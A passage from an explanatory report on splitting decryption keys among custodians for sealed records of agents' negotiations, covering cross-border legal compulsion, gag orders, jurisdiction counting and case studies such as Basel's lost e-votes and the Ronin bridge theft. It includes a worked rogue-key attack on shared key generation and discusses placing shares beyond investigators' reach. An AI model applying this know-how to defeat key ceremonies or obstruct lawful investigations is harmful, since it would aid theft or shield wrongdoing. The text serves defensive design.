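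The Act covers email, telephone, social media and cloud storage companies, but not every company that does business online. It probably doesn't cover a trust company that only keeps its own share, but it does cover any cloud provider the trust company uses to store that share. The Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data, so a custodian can protect a cloud copy by encrypting it before uploading it and keeping the key elsewhere.

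It is less clear whether a US court could order a custodian to compute a partial decryption, because a subpoena normally asks for things that already exist. In 2016 the FBI wanted a court to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. The government dropped the request after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court ruled on it. A prosecutor who doubts a court would order the computation might demand the key share itself, which would expose far more.

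The CLOUD Act is also limited to criminal investigations, so a supplier suing over machine parts would need an ordinary civil subpoena. US courts can order people in the US to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, but the Supreme Court held in 2022 that this power does not extend to private commercial arbitration abroad. Firms that choose such arbitration must therefore rely mainly on the custodians' contracts.

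Other countries claim similar powers. The Justice Department lists 16 countries that can compel companies to produce data stored abroad. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had more than 60 member countries in 2019, requires members to be able to obtain data that a person in their territory controls.

### UK notices requiring a key

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police and other authorities serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has a key to encrypted data that they have lawfully obtained or are likely to lawfully obtain. Section 49, as of May 2026, allows notices for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the country's economic well-being, or to let a public authority carry out its statutory duties. The demand must be proportionate, and there must be no other reasonable way to get the data in readable form.

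The Act's definition of a key includes data that helps to decrypt something "with or without other keys", which seems to fit a share. Someone who has the encrypted data and everything needed to read it can usually comply by handing over the readable text. Officials can insist on the key itself only in special circumstances, and they must consider what else the key protects. But someone who cannot decrypt the data alone must hand over any key in their possession. Splitting a key may therefore have an unwelcome effect in the UK, because a sole key holder with a copy of the record could decrypt just that record, while a custodian may have to surrender a share that works for every record.

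A custodian could offer a partial decryption and argue that taking the whole share would be disproportionate. That argument is stronger if the share is stored in a hardware device that computes with it but never releases it, though police may still seize the device.

Knowingly disobeying a notice is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison in most cases and up to five where national security is at stake. If officials prove that a custodian previously had the key, the court assumes that it still does unless there is evidence to the contrary. Claiming to have lost a share is therefore riskier for a custodian here than in a contract dispute.

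The Act also gives the people whose data is at stake more protection than Clipper did. Authorities must store surrendered keys securely, limit the number of copies and destroy keys they no longer need. Anyone who suffers a loss because an authority breaks these rules can sue it. However, officials may also use a surrendered key on other data for which they could have served a notice.

### The EU e-Evidence Regulation

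The EU has made it easier to reach custodians across borders. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, judicial authorities in one member state can send orders directly to a service provider in another. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) notes that they could not do this before under common EU rules. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, confirms that the regulation has applied since August 2026, and a guide by the law firm Orrick, *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), gives the exact date as 18 August.

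The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. A separate order can require it to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. Providers that don't comply risk penalties of up to 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) applies "regardless of the location of the data". It also lets a suspect's lawyer ask for an order. If prosecutors accuse the supplier of fraud, the supplier could ask them to obtain the manufacturer's record to use in its own defence.

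The rules do not yet work equally well everywhere, and Denmark is outside the system. ComplexDiscovery, a trade website, reports that in March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not fully adopted the companion directive. On the day the Regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries.

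The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023) limits orders to data that the provider already stores when the order arrives, and creates no duty to decrypt. An order might therefore obtain a custodian's stored share, but it does not appear to require the custodian to produce a new partial decryption.

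The preamble also excludes online legal and accounting services if storing data isn't an essential part of the service. An audit firm acting as a custodian may therefore fall outside the Regulation, but a company that sells key storage is probably covered. Online marketplaces where users can communicate with each other are covered, which matters if a marketplace holds its members' encrypted records or one of the shares. Custodians outside the Regulation remain subject to the law of the country they are in, and EU states can still ask each other for evidence through older procedures.

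### When custodians cannot warn each other

A gag order forbids the recipient of a demand to tell anyone about it. If officials serve four members of a 4-of-7 committee separately under gag orders, each member knows only about its own demand. Each may reason that one share reveals nothing, so there is little point in fighting the demand in court. If all four comply, the officials can open the records without the other three custodians or the two firms knowing.

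A UK notice can require secrecy if the police, the tax authority or the intelligence services obtained the encrypted data, or are likely to obtain it, using methods that are reasonable to keep secret to protect an investigation or someone's safety. The duty binds the custodian and everyone else who learns of the notice, and breaking it carries up to five years in prison. A custodian may still consult a lawyer. The Act also provides a defence if software designed to warn that a key is no longer secure reveals the notice automatically, and the custodian could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it. A committee could use such software, but relying on this defence would be risky for a custodian that could easily have switched the software off.

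In the United States, a judge can forbid a communications or cloud provider from telling its customer about a demand for data. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation or delay a trial. Justice Department policy generally limits these secrecy orders to one year. Under the EU Regulation, the authority that issues an order for data informs the person whose data it wants, but may delay doing so. The provider must keep the order confidential.

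The contract can require each custodian to report a demand as soon as the law allows, and to ask the judge whether officials are seeking other shares of the same key. The custodians can also replace their shares at regular intervals without changing the key, a technique called proactive secret sharing.

In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the shares were 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11, and the secret was 7. To replace the shares, the custodians jointly choose a random line that starts at zero and add its heights to their shares. If the line is 4x, its heights are 4, 8 and 1, so the new shares are 3, 10 and 6. Any two of these still give 7. But if officials took custodian 1's old share, 10, and later take custodian 3's new share, 6, they compute 1 instead of 7.

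If the custodians replace their shares every month and erase the old ones, officials have to collect t shares within the same month. Monthly replacement doesn't help if officials serve orders on all the custodians on the same morning, and an order to preserve data may forbid a custodian from erasing its old share.

### Laws that keep a record shut

States can also prevent proper openings. Swire and Daskal point out that US law contains a blocking statute, which is a law that forbids people to give certain information to foreign authorities. It bars US communications and cloud providers from giving the content of communications to a foreign government, unless an exception or a CLOUD Act agreement with that government applies. This applies even if the foreign police are investigating a local crime by one of their own citizens. A key share is not the content of a communication, but an encrypted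 log of two agents' negotiations may well be. If a US cloud provider has the only copy of the log, the foreign police cannot read it with the custodians' help alone.

Other blocking statutes could apply to the custodians themselves. A French law of 1968 forbids supplying commercial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before anyone gives foreign courts or police data stored in China. French authorities have rarely prosecuted anyone under the 1968 law, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that it does not stop American courts from ordering people to produce evidence. A cautious trustee might still refuse to help, since it gains little from opening a record and could face prosecution. A trustee with offices in France and the United States could receive an American order to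 act and a French warning not to.

The e-Evidence Regulation has a procedure for such conflicts. A provider that believes compliance would break the law of a country outside the EU has 10 days to object, but can't object merely because the data is stored there. If the issuing authority insists, a court must review the order, and the provider need not comply while the review is pending. The court decides whether to uphold or lift the order by weighing factors that include the interests the foreign law protects and how closely the case is connected to each country.

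Limits on data transfers could also make a custodian in the EU hesitate to help a tribunal elsewhere. A share is a random number that contains no personal data, but the record it helps open may name the manager who approved the price. EU law restricts the export of such data. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order for the data has effect only if it is based on an international agreement, though other grounds for a transfer may apply. The parties can reduce the problem by decrypting the record inside the EU and removing names the tribunal doesn't need before sending it.

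Sanctions can stop custodians more abruptly. If a government sanctions the supplier, custodians under that government's jurisdiction may have to refuse the supplier any service, including an opening. They can usually apply for a licence, but getting one may take months. Governments can also sanction a custodian. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. (Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court.) Even a court can therefore lose the use of a share it keeps with a foreign technology company.

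When two countries break off diplomatic relations, their governments may not answer each other's requests for evidence. The Justice Department notes that such requests can take many months even when relations are good. Private custodians could still answer the tribunal directly if their own country's law permits it, but they may struggle to get paid or to confirm that a foreign court order is genuine.

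A state can generally forbid custodians to act more easily than it can compel them. Officials have to find and serve each custodian they want to compel, whereas a single published ban binds every custodian in the country. A ban does less permanent damage than a forced opening, because the record can still be opened later if the shares outlast the ban. But a supplier with six years to sue may lose its case if the ban lasts seven.

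### Counting custodians by state

No state should be able to compel t custodians, since it could then open the records, or n − t + 1 custodians, since it could then block every opening.

Suppose seven custodians are spread over three countries, with three in one country and two in each of the others.

| Access rule | Custodians needed to open | Custodians needed to block | What the country with three custodians can do alone |
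|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | Open every record |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | Block every opening |

However seven custodians are divided among three countries, at least one country has three or more. That is enough to open records under 3-of-7 and to block opening them under 5-of-7. Under 4-of-7, no single country can do either as long as none has more than three custodians.

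Dividing the custodians between two countries is never enough, whatever the size of the committee. A committee passes the test only if no state can reach more than t − 1 custodians or more than n − t. These two limits add up to n − 1, so the lower one is less than half of n. With only two countries, one of them has at least half the custodians. The smallest committee that passes is therefore 2-of-3, with each custodian in a different country.

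The rule protects only against one state acting alone. In the 4-of-7 committee above, any two of the three countries have at least four custodians, so together they can open or block records. To withstand any two states, seven custodians would have to be spread across at least six countries, with two in one country and one in each of the others. Parties who find this excessive should at least check which states can act almost as one. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a prosecutor in one EU country can now send orders directly to providers in another, so it is safer to count the EU as one state when testing whether custodians covered by the regulation could be forced to open records.

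### One custodian, several states

States other than the one where a custodian is registered may be able to force it to act or stop it from acting, so counting custodians by registered address understates the risk. The state where a company is incorporated can change the rules it operates under or ban it from acting. The state where its parent company sits may be able to force the parent to obtain the key share. A state can also question or arrest employees who live in its territory, and its police can seize servers there. If a foreign cloud provider runs the servers, the provider's home state may also have a claim on the data.

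The committee below has three custodians incorporated in Germany, two in the UK and two in the United States, so it passes the test for 4-of-7 if only the place of incorporation counts.

| Custodian | Incorporated in | Other ties | States that may reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University archive | Germany | None | Germany |
| Trust company | Germany | US parent company | Germany, US |
| Audit firm | Germany | Keeps its share with a US cloud provider | Germany, US |
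| Arbitration institution | UK | None | UK |
| Escrow company | UK | The employees who can use the share live in Germany | UK, Germany |
| Trade association | US | None | US |
| Non-profit | US | None | US |

With the other ties included, Germany and the United States each have jurisdiction over four custodians, enough for either country to open every record alone or block every opening. Replacing the German trust company with one that has no foreign parent and giving staff in the UK control of the escrow company's share would fix this by leaving each country with jurisdiction over three.

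Some of these ties are uncertain. The Justice Department says that whether a parent controls a subsidiary's data depends on the facts of the case. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) notes that the CLOUD Act does not define the phrase. The UK Act is more explicit. It treats a person as possessing a key if someone under their control has it or if they have an immediate right to it. The parties should count a doubtful tie as a real one unless a lawyer in the relevant country advises otherwise.

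A tie to a custodian may also let a state compel it to act but not stop it from acting. An American parent might be able to order its German subsidiary to produce a share, while a particular US sanction might not bind the subsidiary. It is therefore better to count separately the custodians each state can compel and those it can stop. Companies also change owners and move their data, so both counts soon go out of date.

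### Confidentiality or obstruction

Spreading shares abroad makes some investigations harder, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable. The Justice Department argues that governments need timely access to evidence of serious crime and can't send separate requests to every country where a company keeps pieces of its data. In 2018, the European Commission estimated that more than half of all criminal investigations involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence, as Swire and Daskal report.

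Under the CLOUD Act, investigators can demand data from the company that controls it, wherever the pieces are stored. This works for a cloud provider, which can collect the pieces from one office, but not for a well-designed committee, because no single company controls enough shares. Investigators would have to go back to slow requests between governments, as the parties would have intended.

Price-fixing is a harder case than the dispute over machine parts. If two suppliers' agents agree to raise prices, both suppliers want the records to stay sealed, and they may choose custodians whom no competition authority can compel. The customers who overpaid have no say in the choice. Governments could respond by requiring companies to keep every key share within the country, but a committee that complied would fail the counting rule.

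One reason to spread shares across jurisdictions is the harm that a single state could do. A government might search records of a foreign manufacturer's negotiations to help its own companies, or to punish people for their politics. The US Justice Department says that the United States does not obtain foreign trade secrets from providers to benefit US firms, but a manufacturer cannot verify this, and other governments may not make the same promise. The department also accepts that countries have a legitimate interest in protecting data from governments that abuse their powers.

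If the shares are spread across countries, investigators can still question the manufacturer's employees, search its offices and demand its emails. They can also ask a second country for help, and its authorities will review the request under their own law. Forcing a 4-of-7 committee spread over three countries to open the records would therefore normally require two states to cooperate, which is slower than one prosecutor's order but much harder to abuse.

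The case for spreading shares is strongest when the agreement gives investigators a lawful way to open the record. The parties could agree that a final court order in a serious criminal case is grounds for opening a record, name the countries whose courts they accept, and require custodians to respond within a fixed time. A prosecutor with a good case could get the record without seizing any shares. Parties who leave out such a provision, and choose custodians mainly because no investigator can reach them, will find it hard to argue that they only wanted to keep their prices confidential.

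## Checking that the custodians are really independent

The repaired 4-of-7 committee has custodians in three countries, and no single state can reach four of them. But all seven may run the same decryption program. Whoever writes that program could copy every share, and the parties would see no sign of it in the list of names and addresses. A common cause is one event or controller that makes several custodians fail or misbehave together. To find one, the parties have to ask what each custodian depends on to do its job.

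### Election trustees who do as they are told

For decades, people have split the key to voters' encrypted ballots among several trustees so that no single official can read how anyone voted. In *REACTIVE* (2024), Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira compared how this is meant to work with what trustees actually do. They also wrote the specification of ElectionGuard, one of the systems they criticise.

Each trustee is supposed to bring a computer and a program from a source they trust, and check every item before decrypting it. But many trustees are ordinary citizens without the tools or training to do this, so they end up "pressing the buttons they are told to press" on devices from the election office. Expert trustees understand the job better, but they too usually have to use equipment from a single supplier. Benaloh and colleagues know of no election in which well-trained members of the public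 used devices and software of their own choosing.

They describe four real arrangements:

| Election | How the key was protected | What stayed in one organisation's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, early internet voting | One device held the whole key, and several officials had to insert tokens before it would decrypt | The device |
| UCLouvain, a Belgian university | Each trustee made a key, and decryption needed all of them | The supply of laptops and, apparently, of software |
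| Switzerland, government votes | Swiss Post held four keys on machines with four different operating systems, and the cantons held others | All four of Swiss Post's machines |
| Franklin County, Idaho, 2022 | Citizens unlocked their devices by fingerprint, and a set number of devices had to decrypt together | The devices, the software and the safe, which also held copies of the keys |

In the Estonian arrangement, the officials' tokens only unlocked the device that held the key, so someone who extracted the key from the device would not have needed the officials. This is easy to confuse with a split key, because both require several people to act before anything opens. Parties who hear that a product requires "three of five approvals" should therefore ask whether the key itself is split or whether five people control access to one whole key.

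Nobody has shown that an authority misused its control in any of the four elections. In Idaho there was little to misuse, since only 113 people voted and nothing linked their ballots to their names. The published details are also sparse. The table is good evidence that organisers tend to take back control, but it doesn't show how often they abuse it.

Benaloh and colleagues give a persuasive reason for this tendency. If a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, the public will blame the organiser and the technology supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys, even if they have no wish to read any votes. In Idaho, the keys on thumb drives were a precaution against broken devices. A company that sells sealing software to manufacturers has the same incentive, because its reputation would suffer if a record failed to open. The parties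 should ask who would be blamed for such a failure, and check whether that organisation keeps spare shares.

Copying keys can also change a committee's threshold without anyone intending it. Suppose three trustees each hold a key and all three keys are needed. If each trustee gives a copy to the neighbour on the left, any two of them hold all three keys, so the rule has become 2-of-3. Benaloh and colleagues recommend this as a way to guard against absence. The arrangement is dangerous only if the parties still believe the rule is 3-of-3.

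A curious official could also ask trustees who merely follow instructions to decrypt a few extra items, and Benaloh and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would notice. Sealed records face a similar risk if a committee secretary forwards requests with a note that the condition has been met. If seven custodians all rely on that note, none of them is checking the condition independently. Each should get the court order or other evidence directly and compare it with the label on the encrypted record key.

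### A key that one custodian chose

Shared software can defeat the key split before anyone seals a record. When custodians generate a key together, each publishes values that let the others check its work, but Benaloh and colleagues found that one published method for elections leaves out a necessary check. They demonstrate an attack that exploits this gap with three trustees, but two are enough to follow it. The example here uses the same small numbers as before, with public values that are powers of 2 modulo 23 and secret numbers modulo 11.

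Custodian 1 is honest. It draws the line 4 + 6x and publishes 2⁴ = 16 for its starting point and 2⁶, which is 18 modulo 23, for its slope. Custodian 2 waits to see these values. It wants the committee's public key to be 13, because it knows that the private key for 13 is 7. The public key will be the product of the two starting values, so custodian 2 publishes 13 ÷ 16, which is 8 modulo 23.

Custodian 2 must now send custodian 1 a height on its own line, although it never drew one. It picks 5 and works out that a slope value of 4 will make the check succeed. Custodian 1 raises 2 to the power of 5 and gets 9 modulo 23. It then multiplies 8 by 4, gets 9 again and accepts. The committee appears to need both custodians, but custodian 2 can open every record alone.

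With numbers of realistic size, custodian 2 would not know the starting point behind the value it published. The usual remedy is to make every custodian prove that it knows its own starting point, which it can do without revealing it. Alternatively, all the custodians can lock in their values before anyone reveals one, so that none can choose its value after seeing the others.

The attack works whenever fewer than t custodians are honest, which means the dishonest ones form a blocking group. It takes four dishonest custodians in a 4-of-7 committee, and those four could open the records without the attack. It takes three in a 5-of-7 committee and only one in a 7-of-7 committee. Parties who choose a high threshold to prevent wrongful openings are therefore the most vulnerable if their software omits the proof.

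The specification of Belenios, a voting system, cites the flawed method, but the attack does not work on Belenios because its designers added a slightly different kind of proof. Benaloh and colleagues show that this version is secure. But if three programmers had each followed the published method faithfully, all of their programs would have been insecure.

Programs written separately by different people can also fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program from the same specification. In a million test cases, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Using different programs still protects custodians from a supplier who plants a back door in one of them, but the parties shouldn't treat the programs as fully independent.

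They are also expensive. To prevent any one program from being used by enough custodians to open or block the records, a committee needs at least three programs, for the same reason that it needs at least three states. A committee that can't pay for three could use one open-source program, have several outsiders review it, and let each custodian compile its own copy. This makes it hard for a supplier to change the program secretly, though an honest mistake would still affect every custodian.

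Simpler cryptography makes review easier. When every custodian's key is needed, the code that generates the keys can fit in a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable custodian can read during the ceremony. When fewer keys are enough, the custodians have to exchange secret messages over several rounds, and Benaloh and colleagues think that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing that code on the spot. Reviewers then have to read the code beforehand, and the custodians have to confirm on the day that they are running the same code.

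### Attested hardware in place of human trustees

Since human trustees do so little, Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing them with devices that can report on their own behaviour. The device could be a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that keeps a key inside and uses it on request. It could also be a secure enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor, which is much cheaper but has weaker physical defences. Both can produce attestations, which are signed statements of what code they ran and what they did with a key. Outsiders can trace the signature to the manufacturer.

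In the proposed design, several enclaves run the same open-source program and generate a split key. An administrator sends them requests and must publish all their attestations. The enclaves regularly replace their shares using proactive secret sharing. If the administrator reports that an enclave has broken down, the others replace their shares without it, which makes the missing share useless even if the administrator lied to keep the machine. After the election, each enclave erases its share and attests to the erasure and to every decryption it performed. Anyone can then check whether somebody decrypted more than the election required.

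This moves the trust to the manufacturers, who have to keep their signing keys safe and build devices that match their attestations. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects of their computations. An attacker may also be able to restore an enclave to an earlier state, erasing its record of having used a key. For that reason, Benaloh and colleagues would avoid saving and restoring an enclave's state, so an enclave loses its share when the power fails and the others have to admit a replacement. An election is over in a few months, but a committee for sealed records might have to keep replacing members for years. Hardware security modules keep their keys through a power cut, but they cost far more and are harder to operate.

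A second difficulty, which matters more for disputes, is that the enclaves decrypt whatever the administrator submits, because they cannot judge it. Election auditors can accept this because they know which totals the administrator was supposed to decrypt and can check the list of decryptions against them afterwards. In the dispute over machine parts, the manufacturer would learn from the list that somebody had opened its record, but by then the supplier would know the manufacturer's price limit. An enclave could check the digital signature on a court order, but not whether a custodian should doubt the order.

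For sealed records, attested hardware therefore works better as a tool for human custodians than as a replacement for them. Each custodian decides whether to help open a record, while the custodian's device keeps the key share inside it and logs every use. The committee should buy the devices from several makers in case one maker's protection fails, as Benaloh and colleagues advise for their enclaves.

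### Three USB sticks in Basel

In March 2026, officials in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 votes, even though they had the encrypted votes and the correct access codes. The canton had let about 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities vote online in the March 8 federal referendums, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026).

The canton's equipment rules, set out in Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (2025), provide for two passwords, one for an administrative board and one for an electoral board. The software generates the keys for the vote from these two passwords. Different people were to keep the passwords on separate PIN-protected USB sticks, with backups, so that the two would be combined only for decryption. This is in effect a 2-of-2 rule, so losing either password means losing the votes.

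On Thursday, March 5, the canton told the federal government that a preparatory step had gone wrong. It informed the public on Friday afternoon, when about 1,800 votes were in the electronic ballot box. On Saturday evening, it confirmed that it could not open the box. A government spokesperson told Swissinfo that officials had entered the correct code on three sticks and none had worked. The people handling the sticks had done this successfully many times before.

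Most of the canton's precautions guarded against misuse. The safe for the computers had an eight-digit PIN, and two groups of people each knew four of the digits. Two people had to record every removal from a safe, and nobody was allowed to leave the equipment unattended. The canton also spread its hardware over several safes and locked rooms, and kept spare computers in case one broke down.

The sticks varied less. The rules name a single current model, a Kingston DataTraveler, for all the PIN-protected sticks. Sticks of the same model have the same circuits and built-in software, and they may come from the same delivery. All of the canton's sticks also stayed in the town hall, in the care of the same small staff. Three copies protect well against accidents that affect one stick at a time, such as a drop or a spilled coffee, but a defect in the model or a mistake that the staff repeats with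 each stick can destroy all three.

What happened in Basel is disputed. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reported that the canton's first statement mentioned no signs of outside manipulation. The public prosecutor's digital-crime specialists then found what the office called indications of electoral fraud, enough for an initial suspicion. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reported that the prosecutor opened a criminal investigation alongside an external inquiry, and that the canton suspended its e-voting trial until December 31, 2026.

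In Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, a security researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in Swiss Post's system suspects sabotage. The researcher finds it incredible that three working sticks would break at the same time by chance. Many hardened sticks erase themselves after too many wrong PINs, so anyone who could handle all three could have destroyed the passwords without knowing any of the PINs.

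Three independent failures would be a remarkable coincidence, but sticks of the same model can fail together because they share a defect. We therefore can't tell from the failures alone whether the cause was sabotage or a faulty product. An official who misremembered a PIN and tried it on each stick would have caused the same damage as a saboteur. The erasure theory fits the spokesperson's remark about the codes, because even a correct code would recover nothing from an erased stick.

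The canton could have protected itself without knowing the cause in advance. Swiss Post's system requires passwords of 24 to 64 characters, according to Reversemode, and someone can type that many from a sheet of paper. A printed copy in a sealed envelope at a notary's office would have survived a faulty model, a wrong PIN or a fire in the town hall. The copy could also have been stolen, but under a 2-of-2 rule a thief would need the other password too.

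Three other cantons, Thurgau, Graubünden and St Gallen, ran e-voting trials on the same day without trouble. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), the cantonal politician Luca Urgese asked whether they too relied on external hardware and had just been lucky. The question was fair, since a successful count shows only that the sticks worked that day. The three cantons and Basel also depend on the same outside contractor, which builds the standard software installation for their voting computers.

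The lost votes did not change any result, because none of the referendums was close. In a dispute over an agent's record, however, the one record that fails to open may be the only evidence. Basel's officials used their sticks several times a year, but a custodian of sealed records may not touch its share for a decade, so it may discover a fault much later.

### The Ronin bridge

A shared dependency can give an attacker control as well as destroy access, as it did in Basel. This happened in the theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022. Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity, and the bridge held the money that players had moved there from Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Nine validators, which are computers with signing keys, guarded the money, and any five could approve a withdrawal. This was an ordinary 5-of-9 rule, although the keys signed payments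 instead of decrypting records.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Approving a withdrawal took five, and so did blocking one (9 − 5 + 1 = 5), so Sky Mavis was one validator short of being able to do either alone. The committee would have narrowly passed a check that looked only at who owned the validators.

In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, an organisation of players and investors that ran another validator, to help distribute free transactions. The DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems the following March, they obtained the company's four keys and used the old permission to add the DAO's signature as the fifth. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar,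 worth more than $600 million in total. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

Nobody noticed the missing money for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't, even though the loss was visible on a public blockchain the whole time. Wrongfully opening a sealed record may leave no trace, because the record stays where it was and the only change is what the reader knows.

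Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine and announcing that it would add validators. The higher threshold made theft harder, but it also let any two validators block a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four, so it could stop every withdrawal by itself until new validators joined. A committee that discovers that one company controls too many shares should take some of them away, because raising or lowering the threshold only changes which kind of harm the company can do.

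The permission would not have appeared in any register of companies or list of validators. The parties to a sealed record have to ask each custodian who else can use its share, including former contractors, emergency contacts and automated services. They should also give every such permission an end date, so that it lapses even if everyone forgets it.

### X's key-storage servers

The encrypted chat that X, formerly Twitter, introduced in 2025 was simpler to check, because critics needed only the addresses of the servers. X wanted people to be able to recover their messages on a new phone with a four-digit PIN, so it used Juicebox, an open-source protocol that splits a user's secret among several servers. Each server counts wrong guesses and blocks further attempts after too many.

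Those counters are essential because there are only 10,000 four-digit PINs. An operator who controls enough servers and can switch off their counters could try every PIN almost instantly. Juicebox lets different organisations run the servers so that none of them can do this alone. In June 2025 the security engineer Matthew Garrett pointed out that X's servers were all in X's own internet domain. The cryptographer Matthew Green raised similar concerns.

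An X engineer answered that the servers used hardware security modules. If they do, and if X set them up properly, the modules could enforce the limit on guesses even against X's own staff. But users would need evidence of that setup, such as attestations or a public record, and by September 2025 X had not published any. This means that splitting the secret added little protection against X itself, and that users had to rely on modules they couldn't inspect. It doesn't show that X has read anyone's messages.

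Checking server addresses takes a few minutes and is worth doing for any committee whose custodians work online. It can reveal that custodians are connected but can't prove that they are separate, since one company can easily register seven domains.

### Making an inventory of common causes

The parties can look for common causes systematically by listing the same eight dependencies for every custodian. Some of these dependencies can lead to a share being used, some can only stop a custodian from acting, and many can do both.

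| Dependency | How it could lead to a wrongful opening | How it could lead to a lost opening | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Orders staff to use the share | Orders staff to refuse, or closes the business | Ownership records, up to whoever has final control |
| Main funder | Threatens to stop paying unless the custodian helps | Makes the same threat to prevent an opening | Accounts for several years |
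| Software | Hidden code copies the share | A faulty update stops decryption | The program's hash and the name of whoever compiled it |
| Hardware | A flaw lets thieves extract the share | A defect destroys it | Make, model, firmware version and delivery batch |
| Cloud host | Staff or hackers read an unencrypted share | The host deletes the share or closes the account | The contract and the location of every copy |
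| Insurer | Hardly any way | Refuses to cover contested openings | The policy's exclusions |
| Law firm | Advises its clients to accept a weak demand | Advises them all to refuse a good one | The names of the other custodians it advises |
| Appointing body | Appoints people who will obey it | Dismisses people who are willing to act | The rules on appointment and dismissal |

The cases above suggest that the parties should also ask who has permission to use the share on the custodian's behalf, as in Ronin, and who keeps copies of it, as with the thumb drives in Idaho. They should ask who presents the requests and the evidence, because trustees tend to do as they are told. The same inventory should list the states that can reach each custodian.

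The next step is to take each name in the inventory and count the shares it reaches. The limits are the same as for states, so in a 4-of-7 committee no name should reach four shares. The counts for the seven custodians might look like this:

| Name in the inventory | Shares it reaches | Enough to open? | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holding company that owns the trust company and the escrow company | 2 | No | No |
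| A foundation that funds the university archive and the non-profit | 2 | No | No |
| The supplier of everyone's decryption program | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| The maker of four custodians' hardware devices | 4 | Yes, if shares can be extracted | Yes |
| A cloud host that stores the shares of the archive, the audit firm and the escrow company | 3 | No | No |
| An insurer that covers five custodians | 5 | No, it has no access to shares | Yes |
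| A law firm that advises three custodians | 3 | No | No |
| A trade association that appoints two custodians besides itself | 3 | No | No |

The software supplier, the device maker and the insurer fail the test. The committee can have the program reviewed and commission other programs, and it can replace one custodian's device with another make. It can also ask at least two custodians to change insurers, or the insurer could promise in writing to cover openings that follow the agreed procedure.

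The holding company has bought the cloud host, so it can now get two shares as an owner and three as a host. The escrow company is in both groups, which leaves four different custodians, enough to open every record even though each line of the table passed by itself. Sky Mavis was in a similar position, since it had access to four validators through ownership and a fifth through a permission. The parties therefore have to trace each name to whoever controls it, combine the lines that lead to the same controller, and count each custodian once.

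The archive and the audit firm can fix this without leaving the host, by encrypting their shares before uploading them. The host can still delete the shares, so each custodian also needs a copy in another place and on another kind of device. As in Basel, a second copy with the same host would do little good.

No committee can remove every common cause. For instance, all the custodians rely on the same encryption scheme, and someone who broke it would not need any shares. It makes sense to deal first with causes that could let someone open records unnoticed, such as shared software and forgotten permissions, because a wrongful opening can't be undone and the parties may never hear of it. A shared insurer or law firm, which might lead several custodians to refuse to act, is less urgent because the parties would know about the refusal and could sue or look for replacements. Causes that could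 destroy the shares, such as a defective device model, are also among the most urgent.

Custodians will not always know the answers. A university archivist may not know which company made the chip in the archive's security device. Other custodians may have a reason to hide a funder. The contract can require custodians to answer in writing, provide supporting documents and report any change within a set time, with dismissal as the penalty for a false answer. An outside auditor can test a few answers, for example by comparing the program on a custodian's machine with the version the reviewers approved.

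The completed inventory would also help an attacker, since it names the companies whose systems lead to the most shares. The parties could leave the details with an auditor they both accept and show everyone else only the highest count for each kind of dependency. A supplier deciding whether to deal with the manufacturer's agent would then learn that no cloud host stores more than three shares, but not which hosts store them.

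## Setting the threshold: the arithmetic of collusion and absence

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography, found that it could not count the votes in its election because Moti Yung, one of the three people on its election committee, had lost a private key. The association's members had voted for three directors and four officers through Helios, a web-based system that encrypts every ballot. Each committee member held part of the key to the results, and all three had to take part in decrypting them.

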